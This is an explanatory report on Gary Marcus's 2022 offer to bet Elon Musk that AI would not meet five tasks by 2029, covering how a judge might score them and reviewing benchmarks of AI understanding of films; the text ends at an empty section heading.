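# Gary Marcus's 2022 bet offer to Elon Musk on AGI by 2029: the five criteria and how far AI has met them

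## What Marcus offered Musk in 2022

In May 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly offered Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, a $100,000 bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI with the range and flexibility of a human mind, unlike narrow AI that only plays chess or only predicts how proteins fold. Musk expected AGI by 2029. Marcus doubted it and named five tasks he thought AI would still be unable to do that year: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing long programs without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do three of the five, but he never replied to the offer.

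On 30 May 2022, Musk called 2029 "a pivotal year" in a post addressed to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." He also hoped that people would be on Mars by then. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes the post in full. Marcus replied the next day with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which gave his reasons for doubt and the terms of a bet.

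Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and he has long criticised the field's reliance on deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. He wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university who also contributed to the five tasks.

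### Why Marcus doubted the date

The letter starts with Musk's record as a forecaster. In 2015 Musk said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and according to Marcus, he made much the same forecast every year after that. This is a fair reason to discount Musk's dates, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI would progress.

Marcus's argument relied more on rare cases. Deep learning handles everyday situations well because they produce plenty of data, and this can make a problem look nearly solved. It struggles with unusual situations, which produce very little data, while people get by because they can reason from incomplete information. Marcus's example was a Tesla that drove into a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport after its owner "summoned" the car by remote control. He thought the problem was solvable, but that nobody had a robust solution yet and that the field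 would have to invest in ideas other than deep learning to reach AGI within the decade.

Marcus also argued that intelligence includes many different abilities, such as seeing a colour, planning a holiday and understanding a sentence. In 2022, deep learning was decent at recognising objects but much weaker at planning or reading. He wrote that he had been showing audiences the same chart of solved and unsolved parts of intelligence for about five years, and that it had barely changed. A household robot would need far more general intelligence than a self-driving car, because homes vary much more than roads do.

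Marcus's last doubt was about how AI systems are built. People who build complex cognitive systems often fix one fault and cause another. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a fault through the code, but a deep-learning system is too opaque for that, so its makers retrain it, test it again and hope the fault is gone. Marcus recommended that Musk read the logbook that Facebook's researchers published while training OPT, one of the company's AI systems. He considered it a candid record of how messy the process was.

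Most of this is an argument about the techniques of 2022, but AI of any design would count under the terms of the bet. Marcus could therefore be right that deep learning alone was not enough and still lose, if somebody added the missing pieces in time.

### The five criteria and the winning rule

Marcus thought the word AGI too vague to bet on, so he first gave a definition: an intelligence qualifies if it is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whom Marcus credits with coining the term in its current sense, told him he was happy with that. The definition does not decide the bet, however. Five concrete predictions do. Marcus adapted them from a text that he and Davis had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a website that collects people's probability estimates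 for future events. In 2029, he predicted, AI will not be able to do the following:

1. "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on", including who the characters are and what their conflicts and motivations are. Marcus had proposed this test in *The New Yorker* in 2014, under the name "comprehension challenge".
2. "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations", and in doing so go beyond the literal text.
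3. "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". This extends a test from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who asked for a machine that could make a cup of coffee in a stranger's home.
4. "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", starting from a description in ordinary language or from conversation with a user who is no expert. Gluing together code from existing libraries does not count.
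5. "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them from ordinary mathematical prose into symbols that a computer can verify.

The second criterion is about reading a novel. None of the five asks AI to write one.

Marcus ordered the tasks by how hard they are for humans, from the easiest for most people to those that demand a high degree of expertise. He did not predict the order in which machines would manage them. The wording also reflects his doubts about how AI handles rare cases. The third and fifth criteria include the word "arbitrary" and the second and fourth include "reliably", so a system that succeeds in a typical kitchen, or on most novels, has not obviously met those criteria.

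If AI meets at least three of the five criteria in 2029, Musk wins; otherwise, Marcus wins. Marcus reasoned that one or two successes would not show the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. In June 2024 he added that a single system must meet all three. The rule that The Next Web quoted two years earlier did not include this condition. Musk could win even if AI fails the kitchen task, the only one of the five that needs a body.

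The rule also applies if "you (or anyone else)" beat the criteria, so Musk would collect even if the successful system came from a company he had nothing to do with.

### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the evidence on the four tasks that don't require a body comes from language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, and often images and sound, to continue or answer what a user gives them. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known language model when Marcus wrote his letter. In an interview with VentureBeat (2022), he called it and the image generator DALL-E 2 "fun to play with" but said they did not represent the real hard problems in AI, chiefly common sense and reasoning about the everyday world.

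An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools, until a task is finished. One common tool is a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. The model issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, so it can run a program it has just written and fix it if it fails. This ability matters a good deal for the fourth criterion, which Marcus wrote before such agents were widely used.

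A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A benchmark score therefore describes a model together with its set-up, and seeing only one of these scores could badly mislead a reader about the system.

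Nobody has fixed which films, kitchens or proofs an AI would be tested on under Marcus's criteria, or what score it would need to pass, so the criteria are not benchmarks in this sense.

### The stake grows and nobody takes the other side

The money on Marcus's side grew within days. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology and business, thought the bet fair and matched Marcus's $100,000. Other experts then offered their support, and by 3 June the pool had reached $500,000. All of it came from people betting against Musk's forecast, so the figure reflects only the doubters' confidence. Wadhwa and Marcus conceded that the sum was trivial for Musk, but they wanted public figures who talk up AI's near future to stand by their claims.

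Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had suggested placing the bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers in which the money goes to charity. Its co-founder Kevin Kelly offered to help Marcus place the bet, as VentureBeat reported, and to host it beside an older wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. That wager was on whether a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. World Summit AI, an industry conference, offered to stage a debate. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, wrote that passing the tests would show real progress.

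Musk said nothing. When Marcus updated the letter on 7 June 2022 he still had no answer, and none has come to light since.

Nobody accepted the 2022 offer, so no money will be owed whatever AI can do in 2029, and the offer is best understood as a set of public predictions that Marcus was willing to bet on. The terms were also unsettled. Marcus closed the letter by asking Musk to get in touch so that they could agree on the ground rules, which means he regarded the five criteria as a basis for negotiation. The letter names no judge, describes no test procedure and sets no closing date for acceptance. The clarification of June 2024 suggests that Marcus thought the terms still stood at that point.

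Could somebody other than Musk have accepted? Marcus addressed the letter to Musk alone, but others noticed the opening. Two weeks later Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), a column on forecasting by the blogger Scott Alexander, called the bet "purely hypothetical" for want of a reply. Alexander added that, on the odds then showing at Metaculus, a stranger with $500,000 to spare could expect to make money by stepping into Musk's place. No such person is known to have come forward. The nearest thing to a taker is Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, with whom Marcus agreed a separate bet on ten tasks in December 2024, set out by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

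In June 2022, the forecaster Matthew Barnett turned all five criteria into public questions on Metaculus. Marcus had written only "in 2029" in his letter, which left the exact deadline slightly ambiguous. Barnett's kitchen question, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, sets the deadline as "before 2030", so AI has until the last day of 2029.

### Marcus's later offers to Musk

Musk later made bolder forecasts, and Marcus kept offering to bet against them. In April 2024 Musk said in a live audio conversation on X that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong. Moments later, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the sum to $10 million. Musk did not respond. The *Wall Street Journal*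 asked his staff about the bet and got no reply.

The 2024 offer was far more favourable to Marcus than the 2022 one. Under the 2022 rule, Musk wins even if AI fails two of the five tasks. For the 2024 bet, Marcus took Musk to be claiming that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do, so a single counterexample would make Musk lose. "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either," Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*. He listed eleven things that ordinary people do and that he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025, and three more that only the most skilled people achieve, such as a Pulitzer-calibre book. Seven of the eleven, including babysitting and riding a mountain bike on forest trails, need a body, even though the claim was about intellectual work. A failure on any one of the other four would still have been enough for Marcus to win.

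Marcus (2026) noted in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the forecast had not come true by the end of 2025, which would be hard to dispute on such strict terms. He was responding to a new forecast from Musk, who wrote on 31 August 2026 that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus again offered $1 million and again received no reply.

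Marcus described this as the old prediction with the date quietly moved from 2025 to 2027. That is true of Musk's last two forecasts, but 2027 is still earlier than 2029, the date he gave in the 2022 forecast that started the argument. If the 2026 forecast is right, AI will meet four of the five criteria by the end of 2027, because films, novels, code and proofs are all digital in Musk's sense and only cooking requires physical work. Musk needed only three to win the bet, and he had until the end of 2029.

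## What a judge must settle before scoring any criterion

### The deadline

Barnett, in *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, used the same deadline as in his kitchen question, the last day of 2029. On Manifold, a website where people bet mostly play money on each other's questions, a user called vluzko also chose the end of 2029, calling the date ambiguous in the rules of *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*. Astral Codex Ten read the letter differently and described the tasks as things Marcus thought AI couldn't do "before 2029". That would give AI a year less, which is a long time at its recent pace of progress.

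The last day of 2029 fits the letter better as a deadline. Marcus predicted that AI would not be able to do these things in 2029, and that prediction is wrong if AI can do them on any day of that year. An earlier success should also count, as long as that system or a successor can still do the task in 2029.

### Shown, or only possible

A judge must decide whether somebody has to have done the task with AI in public, or whether it is enough that AI could do it. Barnett requires "a public and credible demonstration" of a cooking robot. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI forecaster, similarly required a public document to report the result. These rules let anyone check the evidence, but nobody may bother to produce it. No company makes money by testing its model on hundreds of new novels, so Marcus could win only because nobody ran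 the test.

Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem in their own bet by asking whether a task is feasible within a fixed budget. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* has a similar fallback. If no clear result came out in time, the market's creator would estimate the probability that four months of one engineer's work could get an existing system to that level. The budget matters because a company with enough engineers could tailor a system to a single kitchen or a single branch of mathematics, which would show very little about general intelligence. Even with a budget, the judge has to guess the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

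The letter's wording supports both approaches. Marcus's predictions are about what AI will be "able" to do, but Musk wins only if he or someone else "manages to beat" three of them. The judge can often avoid the choice by running the test. For films, novels, code and proofs, the judge needs access to a language model, suitable material and people to mark the answers.

### How few errors count as reliable

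Marcus gave no number for "reliably", and other people's numbers differ. Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line*, a market on AI reorganising large programs, requires a success rate of about 95%. The system may test and revise its work any number of times before making its one final submission. Barnett allows a cooking robot to fail on no more than 1% of its dishes.

These standards need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

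(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system answers *n* questions without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. This bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Sixty answers without an error therefore support an error rate below 5%, and 300 support a rate below 1%. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a judge who sees one needs roughly 475 trials to support the 1% claim.

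Barnett's minimum of twenty dishes falls far short of this. One failure in twenty is already 5%, so a robot that cooks only twenty dishes has to get all of them right. Even then, the exact formula supports only a failure rate below about 14%. A robot that ruins one dish in twenty on average would have a 36% chance of passing. The twenty-paper test that Marcus and Brundage adopted for proofs has the same weakness.

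A long test can be unfair in the other direction. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Even a system that fails once in a thousand trials would pass only about three times in four. Setting an acceptable number of errors in advance would be better than requiring a perfect run.

The judge must also decide what counts as one trial. Sixty questions about one novel are not sixty independent trials, because a reader who misunderstands the central betrayal will get several answers wrong at once. Twenty dishes cooked in three kitchens are not twenty independent trials either. If a robot succeeds in three randomly chosen kitchens, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of kitchens where it would fail is 63%.

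A judge must also decide how to treat repeated attempts. First Proof is a 2026 test in which mathematicians gave AI systems problems from their own research. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the models together solved perhaps eight problems in the first round, but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". The solutions are good evidence of capability but poor evidence of reliability, because somebody had to find them among the wrong answers. To measure reliability, a judge should score only the answer the system submits as final.

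Marcus's definition of AGI suggests that the standard should be the human error rate, which the judge can measure by giving competent people the same test.

### What "arbitrary" covers

In mathematics, a claim about an arbitrary proof applies to every proof, so one counterexample refutes it. Under that reading, an examiner who wants the AI to fail can pick the longest and most obscure proof in the literature. A judge could instead draw cases at random and measure how often the AI succeeds. The error-rate arithmetic works only for a random sample, because hand-picked cases don't show how often a system fails in general.

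A hostile examiner is still useful because a random sample can easily miss the rare situations that worried Marcus. If one kitchen in 200 has a feature that defeats the robot, a random sample of 60 kitchens will miss it about three times in four. But an examiner with complete freedom could also choose cases that defeat everyone. For example, some published proofs contain mistakes, and no faithful translation of a wrong proof will pass a computer's check. A fair limit would let the examiner choose anything that a competent human could handle.

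Most of the people who wrote rules for these questions set a lower bar than the literal wording. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, vluzko requires success on only 75% of that year's proofs in the mathematics categories of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, AI can pass by handling typical projects such as a website, even if it can't write highly secure code.

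Barnett was more specific about the kitchen. The robot has to cook in at least three ordinary kitchens not seen in training. Its twenty or more dishes must come from an ordinary cookbook, and each must combine at least three ingredients and involve more than plating and microwaving them. The robot gets up to a week to learn where things are and how to use them, and it may take at most 130% of a professional cook's average time. These conditions are sensible, but three kitchens are too few to represent kitchens in general, especially if the robot's maker picks them. A judge could draw a larger random sample, add some difficult cases and report the results for the random and difficult cases separately.

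### Material the system has not seen

A language model has probably been trained on reviews, summaries and student essays about any famous novel. Researchers call a test contaminated when its material was in the model's training data. The model may then score well by recalling other people's answers, so a high score is weak evidence that it can follow a new story. Alexander raised this problem on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. LaMDA, a Google language model, could already discuss *Les Misérables*, so he took Marcus to mean a novel that nobody had discussed before. Marcus and Brundage later wrote a similar condition into their bet.

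For the Manifold market, vluzko plans to take a novel published after the model's training, give the model the full text and ask questions about it. vluzko told a sceptical commenter that *Macbeth* would be useless for this because the training data includes the play and most of the analysis ever written about it. Mathematics competitions raise the same problem. A commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued that a model trained after the contest shouldn't count, since it could have learned the questions and answers. In Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, an olympiad gold medal counted only if the questions were clearly not in the training set, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

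A recent date helps but doesn't guarantee that the material is new. The First Proof team tested its problems on language models beforehand to make sure that no answers were in the models' training data. Scientific American reported that a partial proof for one problem still turned up soon afterwards, in an archived copy of the website of mathematician Martin Hairer, who had set it. Details of novels and films can get out in similar ways, through advance reviews, interviews and earlier books in a series. An unpublished manuscript or an unreleased film would be safer, if the judge can persuade a publisher or studio to lend one.

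The system could also look up answers during the test. The research organisation Epoch AI guards against this in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI has to rebuild existing programs. The AI works without internet access or the original code, and Epoch AI scores the result partly with tests the AI can't see while it works. For proofs, a judge should also check the existing literature, because somebody may already have translated the result into formal language by hand. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI be able to convert recent mathematical results* considers a paper a poor candidate if its main result already has a proof in mathlib. Mathlib is the shared library of Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

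Contamination casts doubt on successes much more than on failures. If a model can't explain the plot of a famous novel even after training on study guides for it, the failure is more convincing.

### Who judges

Marcus would be an awkward judge of his own predictions. The creator of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a Manifold market on a different set of his forecasts, found his scoring of his 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable". The creator plans to follow general consensus instead and not to bet, but admits that consensus is not well defined either.

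For the markets on the five criteria, vluzko states, "Judgment will be by me, not Gary Marcus". A single judge can decide quickly, but the outcome depends on one person's taste. In the code market, vluzko will rely on a "subjective impression" when one program has many small bugs and another has a few serious ones. Barnett wrote detailed rules for the kitchen question but left the final decision to the discretion of Metaculus's administrators. Marcus and Brundage chose a panel that has broad discretion and that both must accept.

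Some discretion in judging seems unavoidable. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts that had come due, rated Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any single human as "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". "Jagged" means that a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. Exact rules protect both sides from a judge who changes the standard after seeing the results, but a system can satisfy them in a way that misses their purpose. A panel both sides agree on is probably the best option for Marcus's criteria, provided it publishes its test procedure in advance. If people take the same test for comparison, the markers shouldn't know which answers came from AI.

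### The strict and the lenient reading

These choices produce two readings of each criterion. On the strict reading, a judge takes the criterion word for word. "Reliably" then means that errors are so rare that users don't need to check the work, "arbitrary" includes the difficult cases a hostile examiner would choose, and "bug-free" means no bugs at all. Somebody must also have demonstrated the ability. On the lenient reading, AI meets a criterion when it does the task about as well as a competent human. A random sample of ordinary cases is enough, and strong evidence from closely related tests can replace a demonstration of the exact task. Both readings use the last day of 2029 as the deadline and require material the system has not seen.

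The lenient reading is closer to Marcus's definition of AGI, which compares AI with humans. The strict reading follows the words Marcus offered to bet on, but it can require more than any human achieves, which is partly why vluzko replaced "bug-free" with a comparison to human programmers. If the two readings lead to different verdicts, the result depends on ground rules that Marcus and Musk never negotiated.

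Each criterion also needs a verdict for two dates, the end of 2025 and December 2026, because AI improved so quickly between them that a fair assessment of 2025 systems can be badly wrong about those of late 2026. Neither date decides the bet, which runs to 2029. AI will almost certainly still meet in 2029 any criterion it meets in December 2026, and it has three more years to meet the rest.

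## Following a film: characters, conflicts and motives

Marcus first proposed the film task eight years before the bet. In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made news for passing the Turing test, in which a program tries to convince people in a typed conversation that it is human. NPR interviewed Marcus about it the following week in *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Asked how many legs a millipede has, the chatbot had replied, "Just two, but Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five." Its persona was a 13-year-old boy, which gave it an excuse for odd answers.

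Marcus thought this was evasion, and in *The New Yorker* he proposed a "comprehension challenge". As he recalled in Scientific American, the goal was a program that could "watch any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video and answer questions" about it. His best-known example, which Slashdot's *Replacing the Turing Test* repeats, was to watch an episode of *The Simpsons* and "tell us when to laugh". A system could list everything on the screen and still miss the joke. Another example, in Vice, was to explain why the people in a video were protesting, which a viewer usually can't tell from a single frame. Marcus also wanted films and books that nobody had summarised on the web yet, so he was already worried about contamination.

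*Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (Paritosh and Marcus, 2016) turned the idea into a test design. Groups of three people play a game that produces questions and supported answers about a story. Ideally, the questions would cover everything people expect each other to learn or infer from it. The 2022 criterion is narrower and doesn't mention humour, which returned in the 2027 bet along with a ban on spoilers.

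### How a language model takes in a film

Software takes still frames from a film at regular intervals, and the language model converts each frame into tokens, the units it processes. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. The model also converts the sound into tokens, or it gets the dialogue as subtitles. The input also includes the question and, usually, time stamps. All of it has to fit in the model's context window, which is the most it can take in at once.

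Google lets paying developers upload video files of up to 20 GB, so file size is rarely a problem. The token count can be. Anand, in *How does Gemini process videos?*, quotes an earlier version of Google's documentation, which gave one frame per second, 258 tokens per frame and 32 tokens per second of sound. A two-hour film lasts 7,200 seconds:

7,200 × (258 + 32) = 2,088,000 tokens

That is about twice what a window of one million tokens can hold. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* now lists a default of 70 tokens per frame for some models. If sound still costs the same, the film fits:

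7,200 × (70 + 32) = 734,400 tokens

Fewer tokens per frame mean a coarser picture, so the model may no longer be able to read a letter or recognise a face at the back of a crowd. Dialogue takes far fewer tokens than images. In the films collected for *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026), the subtitles come to about 14,000 tokens per film, or 2% of that total.

Most of a film's frames never reach the model. Cinema films normally run at 24 frames per second, so sampling one per second keeps 7,200 of the roughly 172,800 frames in a two-hour film. Google's earlier documentation warned that this can lose the details of fast action. Researchers often use far fewer frames to save money. If a model gets 256 frames from the same film, they are 28 seconds apart, and a two-second glance between two conspirators has about a 7% chance of being captured.

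Since 1 September 2026 Google has offered another method, announced in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026). The model selects which parts to watch and at what speed, and according to Android Authority it also selects between frames, sound and transcript. The fixed number of tokens per second now applies only to the older, static method, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. Google advertised up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy, but PPC Land pointed out that these figures come from different benchmarks, and that the benchmark with the largest saving showed the smallest gain in accuracy.

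### Tests on whole films

In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Movie Facts and Fibs from 53 films averaging 88 minutes. They chose older films with few online reviews, so that models were less likely to know the stories already. After watching the films, annotators wrote 868 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim that differ as little as possible. The model judges each claim separately and scores only if it gets both claims in a pair right, so random guessing would average 25%.

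Human viewers scored 84.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49.8%. The viewers had the advantage of hearing the film, while the models got only frames and subtitles. But the viewers had to answer from memory, without notes, while the models had their material available as they answered. Only one person answered the questions for each film, so the human score is a rough estimate.

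A newer test found a similar gap between people and AI. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 628 multiple-choice questions about 61 films made no later than 1963, on topics including plot, character, setting and symbolism. People, who could go back and check scenes, scored 82.0% on a sample of ten films. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Google's best at the time, scored 61.1% with the full video and sound.

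Both teams also withheld parts of the film to find out where the scores came from:

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Zaranis and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, Bamman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the film | 45.4% | 26.6% |
| Frames only | 37.9% | 39.3% |
| Subtitles or transcript only | 58.9% | 48.1% |
| Picture and dialogue | 63.8% | 61.1% |
| Human viewers | 84.1% | 82.0% |

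Guessing would score 25% on both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved most of its full score with subtitles alone, while both models scored only 13 or 14 points above guessing with frames alone. A model could therefore do fairly well on many films by reading the dialogue without watching them.

None of the models that Bamman and colleagues tested with 64, 128 and 256 frames gained more than 3.6 points from the extra frames. Moving from 256 silent frames to the full video with sound added 21.8 points. A separate experiment by Zaranis and colleagues suggests that finding the right frames is a large part of the problem. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the subtitles and frames from the relevant scene, its score on about a hundred pairs of claims rose from 59.4% to 74.0%.

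Memory affects scores even for obscure films. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.4% when given only the title and year, but only 27.9% when given a Wikipedia synopsis, perhaps because it rejected any claim that the synopsis didn't mention. Bamman and colleagues gave three stronger models only the titles and years, and each answered about 40% of the questions correctly. They then removed 151 questions to bring this down to chance, which explains the low first figure in their column. Questions about symbolism and representation were among those the models answered best from memory, because people often discuss these topics online. The remaining questions are a better test of watching a film, but they include less interpretation.

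### Facts, motives and twists

On these two tests a model only has to recognise the right answer. Marcus's criterion is harder because the model has to tell somebody what is going on. Shaar and colleagues came closer to this with 6,327 open-ended questions about 94 films from 2023 or later, covering what characters believe, whom they trust and how they come to know things. One question is how Logan's trust in Wade has changed during *Deadpool & Wolverine*. A full answer has to connect three scenes, in which Wade makes Logan a promise (minute 35), Wade admits he may not be able to keep it (minute 61) and Logan sees it fail (minute 112).

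The score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many required claims an answer includes with how rarely it contradicts the facts. The best system with video and subtitles, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, scored 0.304. No model scored above 0.175 from subtitles alone. The best score from a screenplay, which describes the action as well as giving the dialogue, was 0.544.

Qwen3.6 scored 0.44 on questions about what a character wrongly believes just before acting on that belief, but only 0.20 on those about how a character's understanding changes and 0.20 on those about the chain of events behind a belief. The two low scores suggest that it may struggle with plot twists, which usually change what somebody believes about earlier events.

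These low scores don't show how far AI is from human viewers, because Shaar and colleagues didn't measure how well people do. A person who gives a short, sensible answer would also leave out some of the required claims. The study tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download but which lag behind the best commercial ones. Language models wrote the questions from the screenplays, and when two people checked 494 of the claims, both agreed that the film's facts supported the claim in only 80.4% of cases.

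Models do seem to struggle, though, to connect events that are far apart in a film. In *Narrative Aligned Long Form Video Question Answering*, Jain, Doshi and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,400 open-ended questions about 88 films and found that leading models consistently failed when the evidence lay far apart. Their system, which stores chains of events in memory, improved such answers by at most 3%. *SagaQA* (2026) has questions that span 20 consecutive television episodes, or about 20 hours, which is far more than Marcus asked for.

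There is less evidence on irony. The closest is a set of questions by Bamman and colleagues about who knows what and when, such as who is the first to see a doctor enter a room. The possible answers to that question include a character and the audience. Dramatic irony depends on the audience knowing something that a character doesn't, but a model can notice such a gap without understanding why it is funny or frightening. Zaranis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on events that the film shows openly, but worse on unstated intentions and on events that a viewer has to piece together. Neither benchmark has a category for humour, so they don't cover the *Simpsons* part of Marcus's original challenge.

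### Short clips and newer models

With short clips, a model doesn't have to remember two hours of story. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used 975 story clips lasting from 22 seconds to five minutes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.66% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while six graduate volunteers got 77.64% on a smaller set. The gap is about half the size of the gap on whole films, although the questions are different.

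Gemini 3 Pro was quite good at working out when somebody spoke but very poor at marking the speaker's face, where its boxes overlapped the correct ones by an average of only 7.74%. The picture even seemed to interfere on narrative questions, where Gemini scored 69.02% with sound alone and 65.74% with sound and picture. These results suggest that a model might give a line to the wrong character. But marking a face precisely is a different skill from identifying who is speaking, and Liu and colleagues found that Gemini's open-ended answers were no better on clips where it marked faces more accurately.

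The best evidence on newer models comes from outside film. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 115 video benchmarks for shortcuts. On 35 of them, a system that never saw a frame scored almost as well as a model given the full video. The team then selected 840 of the hardest questions that had survived a series of such checks. On these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.5% and human volunteers scored 55.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from earlier in 2026, roughly matched the volunteers at 54.7%.

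This doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra follows a film better than people do, because all the questions can be answered without sound, and many are about small movements, positions or the order of events, which people easily miss. The three leading models also did worse on videos longer than ten minutes, though GPT-6 Astra's score fell the least. Still, its lead of almost 25 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how quickly visual understanding has improved. Length may also matter less than it did. According to PPC Land, Gemini 3.7 Flash with Google's new method reached roughly 90% on 1H-VideoQA, a benchmark of questions about long videos.

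It is less clear that choosing what to watch helps a model follow a story. Song and colleagues ran five models as agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, with tools for tasks such as cropping, zooming and picking frames. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 20 points higher with the tools than without them. But Qwen3.6 did worse when Shaar and colleagues let it search the films for evidence than when they gave it evenly spaced frames and all the subtitles. An agent can easily search for a scene that the question mentions, but it may never look at an earlier scene that explains it, because nothing in the question points there. A stronger agent could avoid this by watching the whole film before searching.

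None of these whole-film tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of December 2026.

### A test on newly released films

A judge could settle most of this by testing the system on about twenty films from several genres, each in its week of release, or earlier if the studios agree. The system would work offline and receive the picture and sound. Subtitles seem fair, since any viewer can turn them on. A screenplay or an audio description would be unfair, because both put into words what a viewer has to see.

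People who have just watched each film write fifteen questions about it. A third could cover facts, a third motives, and the rest irony, twists and details shown only visually. *Video-Holmes* (2025), which has questions about hidden relationships and clues in short detective films, is a useful model for the twist questions. Other viewers then watch each film once and answer the same questions. Markers compare all the answers with a list of required claims, without knowing which answers came from AI. A word limit stops a system from scoring well by mentioning every possibility.

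Twenty films give 300 questions. If the system gets about 85% of them right, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points either way, and somewhat more because mistakes tend to cluster by film. At the $0.10 per question that PPC Land reports for Gemini 3.7 Flash, running the AI once would cost about $30. Most of the expense would be paying people to watch the films.

The judge should also run the test with only the title of each film, and again with only a transcript. A good score from the title means the story has leaked or is easy to guess. If the AI scores as well with the transcript as with the whole film, the questions don't test watching and need replacing.

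The total score can hide serious mistakes, so the judge should look for three kinds in particular:

- **Invented scenes.** Some questions should be about things that never happen, such as why the sister burned a letter when nobody burned one. A good answer points this out. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) includes a harsher check, in which the model has to name the first or last action in a blank video. Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate as the blank video got longer.
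- **Confused characters.** Disguises, similar faces and voices from off screen all make it harder to tell who did what. Asking who knows a secret at a given moment is a good test, because the answer depends on who was in the room.
- **Missed visual cues.** A missing wedding ring or a silent look can change the meaning of a scene without a word of dialogue. These questions separate a system that watches the film from one that only follows the conversation.

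The scoring should also weight mistakes by how much they matter to the story. Naming the wrong murderer is much worse than getting the colour of a coat wrong.

### The verdict on the first criterion

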